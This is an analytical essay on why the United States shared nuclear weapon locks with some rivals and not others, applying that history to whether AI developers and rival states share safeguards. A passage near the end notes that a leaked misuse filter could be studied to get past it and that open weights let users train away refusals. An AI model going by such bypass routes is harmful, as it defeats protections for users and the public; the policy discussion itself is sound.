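Eleven days after the article appeared, Tim Dierks proposed a way around that difficulty on an email list for cryptographers. *Open-source PAL* (Dierks 2007) suggested that someone develop a permissive action link whose whole design was public. Dierks thought some nuclear states could benefit from the education and might not trust a lock from the United States. With an open design, Pakistani engineers could build the lock themselves and inspect every part to make sure it contained no kill switch.

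The idea fits how cryptographers work. They publish their methods and keep only the keys secret, on the principle that a good system should stay secure even against someone who knows how it works. Governments worldwide protect secrets with published ciphers for this reason.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin answered three days later that he did not think the project would be fruitful. He wrote that it is easy to make a circuit that keeps a bomb from arming, but hard to make sure that it will withstand a determined attack, "and that's very design-dependent". An open project could publish a sound way of checking codes, but its contributors could not explain how to build the lock into a Pakistani warhead without knowing what was inside one.

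Bellovin's objection is decisive against an open version of a modern American PAL but less damaging to a more modest project. An open design for the part that stores and checks codes would still save a new nuclear state some work and mistakes, and its own engineers could then do the secret part. But American volunteers would have had to avoid Restricted Data, so the project would have become harder to publish as it became more useful.

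### What is known about Pakistan's own locks

Kidwai says that Pakistan's own engineers solved the problem by developing what Sanger calls "Pak-PALs". He told Sanger that they were just as safe as the American version, and Pakistani officials have described them as the "functional equivalent" of PALs since the early 2000s.

Lewis doubted that the two were equivalent. He concluded from published descriptions that Pakistan installs the devices when it makes the weapons, and that the authorities give the pilot or missile crew a code shortly before use. He thought the devices were probably coded controls operated from the cockpit or the launcher, without the tamper resistance of a modern American PAL. If so, they would work roughly as the first American locks did, stopping a disobedient crew but not necessarily a well-equipped thief. An older text quoted in the blog post *Security of Pakistani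 nuclear weapons* (2017) also calls the Pakistani system less sophisticated than PALs, but reliable enough to prevent unauthorized arming.

Ejaz Haider, a Pakistani journalist, asked why anyone should be sceptical of a Pakistani lock, since the country could do a great deal without telling the world how. He had a point, and Windrem also thought that a state able to build a nuclear weapon could easily build a PAL. But only Pakistan knows whether it took the trouble to build a strong one.

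For most of this period the locks were a second line of defence, because Pakistan reportedly stored the nuclear cores of its warheads apart from the other components, and both apart from the missiles and aircraft. Feroz Khan adds that at least two people, and in some cases three, must act together when handling the weapons.

Outsiders can confirm very little of this. In two assessments in November 2007, American intelligence judged the arsenal safe under the conditions of the time. But in 2009 CIA director Leon Panetta said that the United States lacked the intelligence to locate all of Pakistan's nuclear weapons sites, according to Eurasia Review's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*. That summer intelligence officials told President Obama of "ambiguous" evidence that the Pakistani Taliban might have acquired a bomb, as the Taipei Times (2012) reported from Sanger's book. No such bomb ever appeared.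 Washington's general confidence in the arsenal was of little use when a specific threat was reported, because nobody there could count Pakistan's weapons and confirm that none was missing.

Kidwai answered American worries by pointing out that in 2007 the US Air Force had lost track of several of its own nuclear weapons for 36 hours while flying them between bases.

### What the United States offered India

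There is no public evidence that the United States ever offered India PALs, or that India asked for them. The 2002 law on protecting nuclear devices covered both countries. Indian experts attended a Sandia course on physical protection that May, and an American delegation went to India in 2003 to discuss reactor safety. All of this concerned civilian facilities or general methods.

India had the same legal status as Pakistan and was even less willing to appear in need of help. The Congressional Research Service reports that India had refused most technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency for that reason. American officials also worried less about India, because it had kept its weapons under strong civilian oversight and the armed forces largely at a distance, and because no Indian scientist was known to have met bin Laden. But India has said almost nothing about how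 it prevents unauthorized use, and outsiders know less about its locks than about Pakistan's. Those locks have mattered more since 2018, when India first sent a submarine on patrol with nuclear missiles.

India and Pakistan made a modest arrangement of their own in February 2007, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk from accidents with nuclear weapons. It obliges each to tell the other about a dangerous accident. Sandia later published *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents* (Mishra and Ahmed, 2014), a study by an Indian and a Pakistani researcher of how to support the agreement. An American weapons laboratory could sponsor this kind of work without access to either country's warheads.

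### Short-range weapons, the fighting of May 2025 and a new commander

A senior Bush administration official told Sanger in 2008 that he worried about extremists trying to infiltrate the laboratories and about what would happen when Pakistan moved its weapons. Terrorists might provoke a confrontation with India in the hope that the army would send small nuclear weapons toward the front, where they would be easier to seize. When Sanger published this in January 2009, Haider replied that Pakistan's strength lay in ballistic missiles, not battlefield weapons. Two years later Pakistan tested Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, so short that Pakistan could use it only near the front, against an invading army.

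Michael Bronner recounts in a commentary that Pakistan's foreign secretary justified such weapons by India's much greater conventional strength. These weapons make use control more valuable but more awkward. A battery near the border could lose contact with headquarters or be overrun within hours, so the army would be tempted to give its officers the codes early. Kidwai said in 2006 that Pakistan did not plan to delegate authority over nuclear weapons. Feroz Khan, in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019), expects Pakistan to refine arrangements for "partial or full pre-delegation" as its communications improve. A lock can't stop a local commander who already has the code, though it still guards against thieves and junior soldiers.

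In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Indian missiles hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including Nur Khan at Chaklala, close to the garrison where Sanger had interviewed Kidwai at Strategic Plans Division headquarters. The Pakistani military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. A ceasefire followed the same day.

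No public evidence shows that Pakistan assembled or moved warheads during the fighting. The strikes still gave its planners a practical reason to spread the codes among more people in case a missile destroyed the headquarters, a choice they would have faced even with American locks.

In November 2025, Pakistan amended its constitution to abolish the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and make the army chief, Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces. The amendment also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints this commander from the army, on the army chief's recommendation. A single chain of command may make it clearer whose orders a missile crew should obey. But it also leaves fewer senior people outside the army who could refuse an improper order, and a lock does not restrain the people who control its codes.

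American and Pakistani experts still discuss how to prevent unauthorized use, but the reviews they now discuss would require much less of Pakistan than PALs. In May 2026 they held an online workshop on "fail-safe reviews", in which a country examines its own safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that participants recommended using reviewers who do not currently run the forces, and promising staff that they will not be punished for reporting weaknesses. Pakistan would keep the results secret and admit no outsiders.

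The Americans were offering experience from their own reviews of 1990–92 and 2022–24, but they could not share the findings of the second. The Biden administration kept that entire review classified, partly so that other countries would not think they had to publish theirs. The participants noted that only a few people in Pakistan see the risks across the whole nuclear system from day to day, and agreed to plan another meeting for 2027.

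## Why some transfers happened and others did not

The other country's hostility did not determine whether the United States shared use-control technology. American officials told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1990s they refused to give China even an old lock, although relations with Beijing were far less dangerous and Chinese scientists kept asking.

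In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked why a state shares nuclear safety and security technologies with some rivals but not others. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz picks out two factors from Ding's answer, how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

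### Complexity, tacit knowledge and trust

A country can share a simple technology by describing it, but a complex device depends more on tacit knowledge, such as which designs failed and which test results misled the builders. Foreign engineers have to work alongside the builders to learn this knowledge.

Louis Rosen, a Los Alamos physicist, gave China similar advice in 1981. When Vice Premier Fang Yi asked how the country could catch up in science, Rosen told him to send hundreds of its brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year. Hecker thinks Chinese weapons scientists who visited American laboratories also cared more about how Americans did research than about particular facts, which soon go out of date.

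Working together on a device that protects a warhead exposes secrets on both sides. Ding therefore argues that states can share complex devices only where their weapons scientists already work together. Earlier projects on less sensitive subjects give scientists practice in avoiding forbidden topics and reasons to trust each other. In 1988, for example, Soviet and American scientists learned to filter a secret signal out of a measurement at a test site.

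The theory accounts for Ding's four cases as follows:

- **Soviet Union, early 1960s.** The early locks were simple, so a speech and some conversations could convey the idea, even though the two countries' weapons scientists did not work together.
- **Russia, 1990s.** The technology was more complex, but the laboratories had begun to cooperate, and they shared it.
- **China, 1990s.** The laboratories had only limited cooperation, and the United States withheld the locks.
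- **Pakistan, after 2001.** The weapons scientists had no comparable history of joint work. The United States withheld PALs, and Pakistan would not reveal its designs.

Ding claims that a complex transfer requires trust between scientists. Even with that trust, the transfer may fail if a government forbids it or the recipient does not want the device.

### What the other explanations predict

The law, alliances, domestic politics and the recipient's own command system might explain the same decisions. The table shows what each explanation predicts and adds France as a case.

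| Case | What happened | Ding's theory | Legal status | Alliance | Domestic politics | Recipient's command system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Americans shared the idea, but no designs | Share simple ideas | Share unclassified ideas | Withhold | Share only what looks harmless | Little demand, since people watch one another |
| France, from 1970 | Safety advice; guidance on warheads uncertain | Begin with simple advice | Share advice without Restricted Data | Share | Share in secret | Modest demand |
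| Russia, 1990s | Containers, inventory and monitoring; no known lock | Share complex technology | Share unclassified technology | Withhold | Share, for fear of loose warheads | Accept help outside the weapon |
| China, 1982–1999 | Locks refused; help with nuclear materials | Withhold complex locks; simple ones possible | Share unclassified ideas | Withhold | Withhold, for fear of spying | Strong demand for locks |
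| Pakistan, after 2001 | PALs withheld; equipment, training and perhaps ideas shared | Withhold complex locks; simple ideas possible | Withhold locks | Share, as a partner against the Taliban | Share in secret | Accept ideas and training, refuse devices |

Of the possible explanations, alliance with the United States fits the record worst. The United States told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, about permissive action links (PALs), which lock a weapon against unauthorized use, and later spent heavily on Russian warhead security. Yet it withheld PALs from Pakistan, its partner in the Afghan war.

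The law explains the form of American help better than it explains who received it. American officials shared only unclassified or less sensitive information with Moscow and Paris because they had no agreement that allowed more. But the law would have let them talk to China about locks in general terms, and the treaty they cited for refusing did not apply. Congress could also change the law, as it did in 1994 to make exchanges with Russia possible.

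Domestic politics seems to explain every case, but only with hindsight. Someone predicting American policy in November 1962 might reasonably have expected public anger about Cuba to rule out any help to Moscow. The explanation is most convincing for China, because Hecker met officials at the time who opposed closer contact and heard their worries about espionage.

A country's command system helps explain which offers it accepts. The command system accounts for Soviet indifference around 1971 and Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch, but it cannot explain why China, which had seen its army divided and wanted locks, did not get them.

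Ding's theory explains more of the pattern than whether the states were allies, and it gives a reason for the difference between describing a lock and building one into a warhead. The theory has the most trouble explaining China's unsuccessful request for older locks, which were simple enough to share without much trust. Ding could fairly reply that simplicity makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it, but then something else, probably politics, decided the Chinese case.

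### Whether Russia received anything like a PAL

Russia is crucial to the theory because it is the only one of the four cases in which the two sides shared complex technology. But the cases also differ in what was shared or requested. The Soviet Union heard an idea, Russia received equipment and took part in joint engineering work, and China asked for a device to lock a weapon.

German Smirnov, the chief designer at VNIIA in Moscow, co-chaired the working group on storing and transporting warheads. He told Hecker that so much equipment reached Russia because the group handled the least sensitive issues and could therefore move more easily. It supplied railcars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams. This suggests that the exchange succeeded largely because the participants chose subjects that required less trust.

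The monitoring work was more advanced, but it too stayed outside the weapon. Some of the more than 50 proposals that VNIIA sent the Americans in 1994 and 1995 were on "safety components", and that work might have brought the engineers closer to the warhead. But the later work that Andrey Sviridov described to Hecker involved sensors, containers and ways of identifying warheads.

None of this was comparable to the modern PAL that, according to Ding's theory, China could not have received. It also differed from the older lock China wanted, which was technically simpler than Russia's monitoring system but would have acted on the weapon itself.

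Complexity and sensitivity are therefore separate problems. The software for Russia's warhead inventory was complex, yet Russian experts could read its code without learning anything about American warheads. It would have been very simple for an American scientist to say "no" to a French warhead design, but that prospect worried the lawyers far more. Ding's theory might be better if it put less weight on how complicated a device is and more on how much each side must reveal about its weapons.

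Public evidence does not show that any of the five recipients received a modern American PAL, so nobody can compare a successful transfer with the failures. Ding may be right that such a transfer requires close cooperation between weapons scientists, but without a success to examine, these cases are consistent with almost any proposed requirement.

### Whether trust came before the political decision

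Statements by several participants in the Russian exchange support Ding's account of how trust works. Paul White of Los Alamos told Hecker that trust grew through repeated meetings and helped the two governments negotiate the 1994 agreement quickly. Rady Ilkaev of the weapons institute at Sarov said that success with containers for warheads and nuclear material convinced the scientists that they could work together on other subjects. The work became more sensitive over time, from containers in 1992 to a workshop on dismantling warheads in 2000.

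However, Ilkaev thought the work went quickly partly because the countries' top leaders had approved it in as much detail as possible, which avoided most bureaucratic obstacles. If leaders approve both the early contacts and the later transfer, the contacts may not be the main cause of the transfer.

American weapons scientists had personal contacts in the Chinese programme years before they had many in the Russian one. Yang Fujia, who later arranged many of the visits between the American and Chinese weapons programmes, worked in the same Copenhagen research group as Ray Nix, a future Los Alamos physicist, in 1964. Yang first visited Los Alamos in 1978. John Browne, who led the laboratory's physics division, visited several Chinese weapons sites in 1985. In June 1988 Yang brought five weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb.

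Yet cooperation with Russia grew much faster once it began. By the end of September 1993, less than three months after the meeting in Ekaterinburg, the American laboratories had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total. In 1994 Hecker recommended starting cooperation with China on four subjects, including weapon safety. He evidently thought the scientists were ready to discuss it, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards.

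Ding could answer that visits and lectures differ from joint engineering. The 1988 experiment required American and Soviet scientists to solve a secrecy problem together, and Chinese and American scientists had done nothing similar. That difference is real, but the Chinese and Americans lacked joint projects partly because Washington would not approve them. Weak cooperation was therefore a result of American policy as well as a possible cause of it.

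Trust aside, American officials could more easily believe that both sides would benefit from an exchange with Russia than from one with China. Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy atomic energy minister, said that both countries had to benefit or there would be suspicion. Olga Vorontsova, of the institute at Sarov, said early contacts showed that neither Russia nor the United States had a critical advantage in its designs, whereas China's scientists had more to learn from any exchange.

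Trust between scientists and relations between governments usually improved or worsened together, so their effects are hard to separate. The later years of the Russian exchange offer the best opportunity. By then many of the scientists had known each other for a decade, and Vorontsova believed they had shown that sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship". But their governments let the agreement expire in 2005, which suggests that trust between the scientists was not enough to keep the work going.

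Officials in Washington could also override the scientists. Russia's atomic energy ministry understood that the United States would supply modern, fast computers to help it maintain its weapons without testing them. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and Victor Reis, a senior Energy Department official, could not persuade them to allow it. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the exchange in Washington, recalled that the ban remained a sore point for years.

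The Russian exchange suggests that trust helps scientists use the freedom their governments give them, but does not stop either government from withdrawing it.

### What the Cox report interrupted

The Cox report of 1999, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, ended cooperation between Chinese and American scientists before anyone could see where it might lead. Their joint projects had begun only in 1997. American and Russian scientists took more than seven years to get from a private conversation about dismantling warheads to their first formal workshop on it. At that pace, Chinese and American scientists would not have discussed equally sensitive subjects until about 2004.

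Hecker and his colleagues expected to need such a period, so in the late 1990s they proposed work on environmental science and nuclear waste to build enough trust to discuss weapon safety. The Cox report may therefore have prevented the kind of cooperation that Ding considers necessary, but it cannot explain the 1982 refusal.

Unofficial contacts survived, but they did not always build trust between governments. Hecker and his Stanford colleagues held workshops with Chinese nuclear experts for years. Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory assessed several similar dialogues in 2020, and Hecker cites his finding that they helped each side understand the other's thinking but did little to reduce mistrust or change policy.

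### Whether France supports the theory

The French case supports part of the theory. France's talks with the United States moved from general safety advice to more sensitive subjects. The French minister Robert Galley also offered to show Americans all of France's atomic data, which is the kind of exposure Ding expects when one country seeks help with a complex weapon.

However, Nixon decided to help France in 1970, before the two countries' scientists had developed close contacts. The safety conferences followed. By September 1973, after only a few years of limited technical talks, the two governments were already planning negative guidance on warheads. The scientific cooperation seems to have resulted from Nixon's wish to help an ally.

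France would be a strong counterexample to Ding's argument if Americans had given it a complex lock at the start, but the evidence does not show that they gave it any lock. Reports that they gave France advice on warheads are too uncertain to settle the question. Substantial advice that began only after years of missile and safety talks would support Ding's argument, while advice that began in 1973 would suggest that political will can make up for much of the missing history of cooperation.

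The British case supports Ding's distinction between what makes a transfer possible and what makes it happen. British scientists had worked closely with the Americans since 1958 under an agreement that allowed the exchange of warhead data. Conditions were close to ideal for sharing a complex lock, but the British government did not want one.

Later writers have mostly relied on the PAL history without retesting it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from it that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history summarizes Ding's study but does not re-examine its cases.

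### Whether any transfer reduced the risk

The absence of an unauthorized nuclear explosion is weak evidence that American help worked. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has a 0.1% chance of such an explosion each year and that foreign help halves it. The help would raise the chance of going 30 years without an explosion only from about 97% to 98.5%.

Evidence of actual changes is more useful. Smirnov told Hecker that American equipment helped Russia destroy surplus weapons faster. If he was right, the equipment reduced the risk more surely than a lock could, because nobody can steal or misuse a destroyed warhead. But Russian specialists had said in December 1992 that dismantling was already going according to plan, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two governments' laboratories later developed techniques for checking that warheads were being dismantled, but White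 said neither government had ever put them to practical use.

Hecker has visited China about 40 times since 1994 and says safety and security at its main civilian nuclear institute have improved dramatically. American training probably helped, but he also credits China's work with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and China became much richer over the same period. These improvements protect nuclear material, but they do not show that anyone made a Chinese warhead harder to use without permission.

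The evidence that sharing the idea of locks reduced the risk is even weaker, because public sources do not show when Soviet engineers began work on their own locks or how well those locks worked.

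## Whether AI developers should share safeguards with rivals

Since 2020, Americans who work on artificial intelligence policy have used the history of nuclear locks to ask whether developers should share AI safeguards with rivals. These safeguards stop people from misusing an AI system, or stop the system from acting against the legitimate intentions of its developers or users. An accident with one developer's system could harm people in many countries, so even its competitors have a reason to help prevent it. But sharing safeguards may also help a competitor build a better product or weapon.

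### The search for a permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" in 2020. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. That August he discussed the commission's recommendations on a podcast, including export controls, AI safety and the difficulty of protecting digital assets such as algorithms (CSET, *Eye on AI*, 2020).

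A PAL guards only against people, because a warhead does not act on its own. An AI system needs protection against thieves and customers who want help with a crime, but it may also cause harm through its own behaviour. No single safeguard is likely to address all three risks.

NSCAI took up the comparison in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended research on standard ways to keep unauthorized people from using or reprogramming advanced autonomous weapons. It said the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate". A lock that stops a militia from using a captured drone would closely resemble an original PAL.

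The commission was much less confident about a lock on the AI system's own behaviour. It did not know whether any technology could reduce the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation without also making the system much better at fighting. A PAL does not make a bomb more powerful, but software that stops a drone from attacking the wrong target probably also makes it better at attacking its intended target. The commission therefore wanted to consider each technology separately.

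American writers on AI sometimes overstate the Soviet precedent. The commission wrote that the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and RAND also says that technology was shared. The public evidence shows only a speech and some conversations in the early 1960s, and the closest equivalent in AI is publishing a paper.

Ding advised governments to choose how to share a technique based on how complicated it is. A talk or a paper may be enough for a simple idea, but a government that may want to share a complicated technique later has to start building relationships between engineers early.

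In January 2025 RAND, which Matheny had led for more than two years, agreed that early contact was useful but considered it a "safer bet" to avoid technical subjects. It preferred to discuss risk-management protocols, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning levels of dangerous ability that should cause alarm. The United States might also learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design such a system.

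Discussing the subjects that RAND considers safer may not build the relationships that Ding considered necessary. Officials who compare reporting forms get to know each other, but their engineers don't get the practice that Soviet and American scientists got at a nuclear test site in 1988, working together while protecting secret information.

### How a safeguard can make a model more capable

RAND is cautious because many AI safety techniques also improve the model. Its clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer has a language model write several answers to the same question and pays people to choose the best. The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices and adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second.

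If the people rating a model's answers prefer a refusal to instructions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse, just as it learns to write working code if they prefer that to broken code. A developer that learns this method for safety can therefore use it for other purposes. RAND points out that it could as easily teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as American values.

The improvement can be large. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. The small model had no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at doing what people asked. Such a method is especially valuable to developers that are short of computer chips, as Chinese developers are under American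 export controls.

Safety tests can have a similar effect. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get its best possible performance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some models. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack could also give a rival a score to aim for, or material for training a model to carry out such attacks.

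The effect of sharing is hardest to predict in interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. According to RAND, interpretability discoveries have in a few cases led to models that were more efficient but no safer. A scientist who shares such a discovery can't know how a rival will use it.

### Research that rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research the United States and China, or other rivals, could work on without taking too much risk. They considered four dangers:

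- The research could make the most advanced AI more capable, including at harmful tasks.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge.
- It could expose other secrets. A study of how AI might attack a power grid, for example, could require details of the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

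They then applied these to four areas of research. The table gives the main problem they found in each and a way to reduce it.

| Area | Example | Main problem | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security | Agree in advance what they can measure |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government may bend the standard to favour its companies | Keep to knowledge both sides already have |
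| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety experiments | A rival may use them to build harmful systems | Share basic testing software instead |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Testing methods may improve the rival's models | Test less sensitive things, such as bias |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, though they did not rule out the others.

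Verification is safer because it confirms a claim instead of seeking new information. An inspector might check a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, without trying to discover everything the developer used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

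However, many techniques for verifying AI are still immature. That may be partly why they look safe to work on with rivals, since there are few secrets to leak yet. A rival could also plant a weakness in a jointly designed system and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are safe to share mainly because they contain what both sides already know. This limits what either side can learn from them, but agreeing on a protocol can still be useful. For example, two governments that promise to warn each other of AI incidents need to agree on what counts as an incident.

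Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of cooperation, so their ranking does not show which kinds of cooperation are most worthwhile. Ranking by risk favours subjects on which the two sides have little to tell each other. Joint testing is riskier than agreeing on definitions, for example, but it might also prevent more accidents.

### What sharing would mean for three safeguards

The five levels of help with nuclear locks, from sharing the idea to supplying finished hardware, also apply to AI, although the finished product is usually software. The table applies them to three safeguards.

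| What the rival receives | Published training method | Misuse filter | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | Already public | Little risk | Little risk |
| Operating procedures | Mostly public | Little risk in outline | Useful, with some details left out |
| Comments on its own design | May reveal unpublished experience | Exposes the rival's weak points | Exposes the rival's weak points |
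| Full design | Often public | Could help attackers | Could help thieves |
| Finished tool | May improve the rival's model | Could help attackers | Possible with ordinary commercial products |

Developers have little left to decide about sharing a published training method such as RLHF, because researchers described it years ago and anyone can download software for it. The secrets companies still keep are mostly data and tacit knowledge, such as which instructions to give the people who judge the model's answers and which approaches have failed. Sharing that knowledge would help a rival make its model more useful as well as safer.

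**A misuse filter** is a program that checks customers' requests and a model's answers, and blocks dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic explained how it trains such filters from a written list of what to allow and forbid. In its automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. Rivals can use the method to train their own filters.

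Giving a rival the trained filter is riskier. If the filter leaked, attackers could study it privately for as long as they liked, and what they learned might help them get past the original developer's filter too. Unlike a published cipher, a filter has no secret key to protect it, so some of its details have to stay secret.

The developer could keep the filter on its own computers and check the rival's traffic as a service. But the rival would have to send its customers' conversations to a competitor, which it might resist as firmly as Pakistan resisted describing its warheads. A better option may be something like negative guidance. The rival would describe or demonstrate its own filter, and the developer's testers would tell it which kinds of request get through.

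**Protection of model weights** is closest to physical security. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filter. Bucknall and colleagues think each developer must keep its specific security measures confidential, but that rivals could still develop common standards. These might include a way for an outsider to check the protection without seeing the weights. Countries have agreed on cryptographic standards while keeping their own systems private.

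Rival governments have a reason not to give each other this kind of help, because better protection for Chinese weights would keep out American spies as well as criminals. To offer it, the United States would have to care more about criminals getting a powerful model than about losing a chance to steal it. Standards of this kind also do not protect a model whose developer publishes the weights, as several leading Chinese companies do. A user can run such a model without a filter and may be able to train away its refusals.

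### Rival companies

AI companies have more reason to share safeguards with each other than nuclear-armed states do. None of them expects a competitor to attack it, and a serious accident at one could bring strict regulation for all. Employees also move between companies and take tacit knowledge with them, which nuclear weapons scientists in rival countries almost never do. But the companies compete for customers, and better safeguards may help a company win them.

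Several companies have already published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Others promised to do so under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Bucknall and colleagues also cite a separate set of Chinese commitments signed by 17 companies.

Companies also exchange some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, share information about weaknesses and threats under an agreement. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, which gave each company an outside assessment of its models without handing over the weights.

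American antitrust law limits how far AI developers can cooperate on safeguards, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Explaining a filter to a competitor would not usually break this rule, but an agreement among all the large companies to hold back new models until each had such a filter might, since customers would have to wait. A common protocol that commits companies to delay can therefore carry more legal risk than a published technique, even though Bucknall and colleagues consider common protocols one of the safer things for rivals to share.

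On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Although the suit is not about sharing safeguards, it gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about private safety meetings, since a plaintiff could claim that competitors made a deal at one.

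Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman's view fits exchanges like the 2025 tests, which the two companies ran without a waiver, but Amodei's request makes more sense for any agreement to delay a model.

The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which exchanges the government considers harmless, but this guidance would not stop private customers from suing. An exemption could prevent those lawsuits, but large companies might use it to agree on expensive requirements that smaller competitors cannot meet.

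### Rival states

Governments do not need an antitrust waiver to talk to each other, but they have more to fear from helping a rival. American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

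NSCAI had recommended seeking such a commitment in 2021, when Chinese participants in unofficial talks were hesitant about it. The commission accepted that nobody could verify such a promise but thought it might still reassure both sides. The 1971 agreement with Moscow included a promise about unauthorized use that nobody could verify either.

The United States and China resumed talks on AI under President Donald Trump. Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the two governments agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. They held the first in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

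During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in the next round, planned for Shenzhen that month. This could go further than RAND advised, because testing methods can reveal how to get more out of a model. But "best practices" may mean only general procedures, which are much safer to discuss.

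The incident channel fits RAND's advice better. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1971 nuclear agreement defined more precisely which events required a warning and how to send it. Without similar rules, an official who learns that a model has behaved dangerously may hesitate to tell a rival government, especially if the warning would embarrass a company at home.

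Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give the United States insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That prospect may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

Unofficial contacts are much broader. Western and Chinese scientists meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they have discussed joint research on verification. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers.

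If Ding is right about the value of earlier cooperation, this is a better start than American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-authors, and university scientists may know little about companies' unpublished safeguards. Those companies employ the people who would have to trust each other before their governments could share a complex technique.

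### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, makes that trust harder to build. The new model learns some of the stronger one's abilities at much lower cost. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

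Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

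The agencies' accusation of 8 September 2026 resembles the one in the 1999 Cox report, but this time the dispute did not end the talks. The two governments agreed on the AI dialogue less than three weeks after the accusation.

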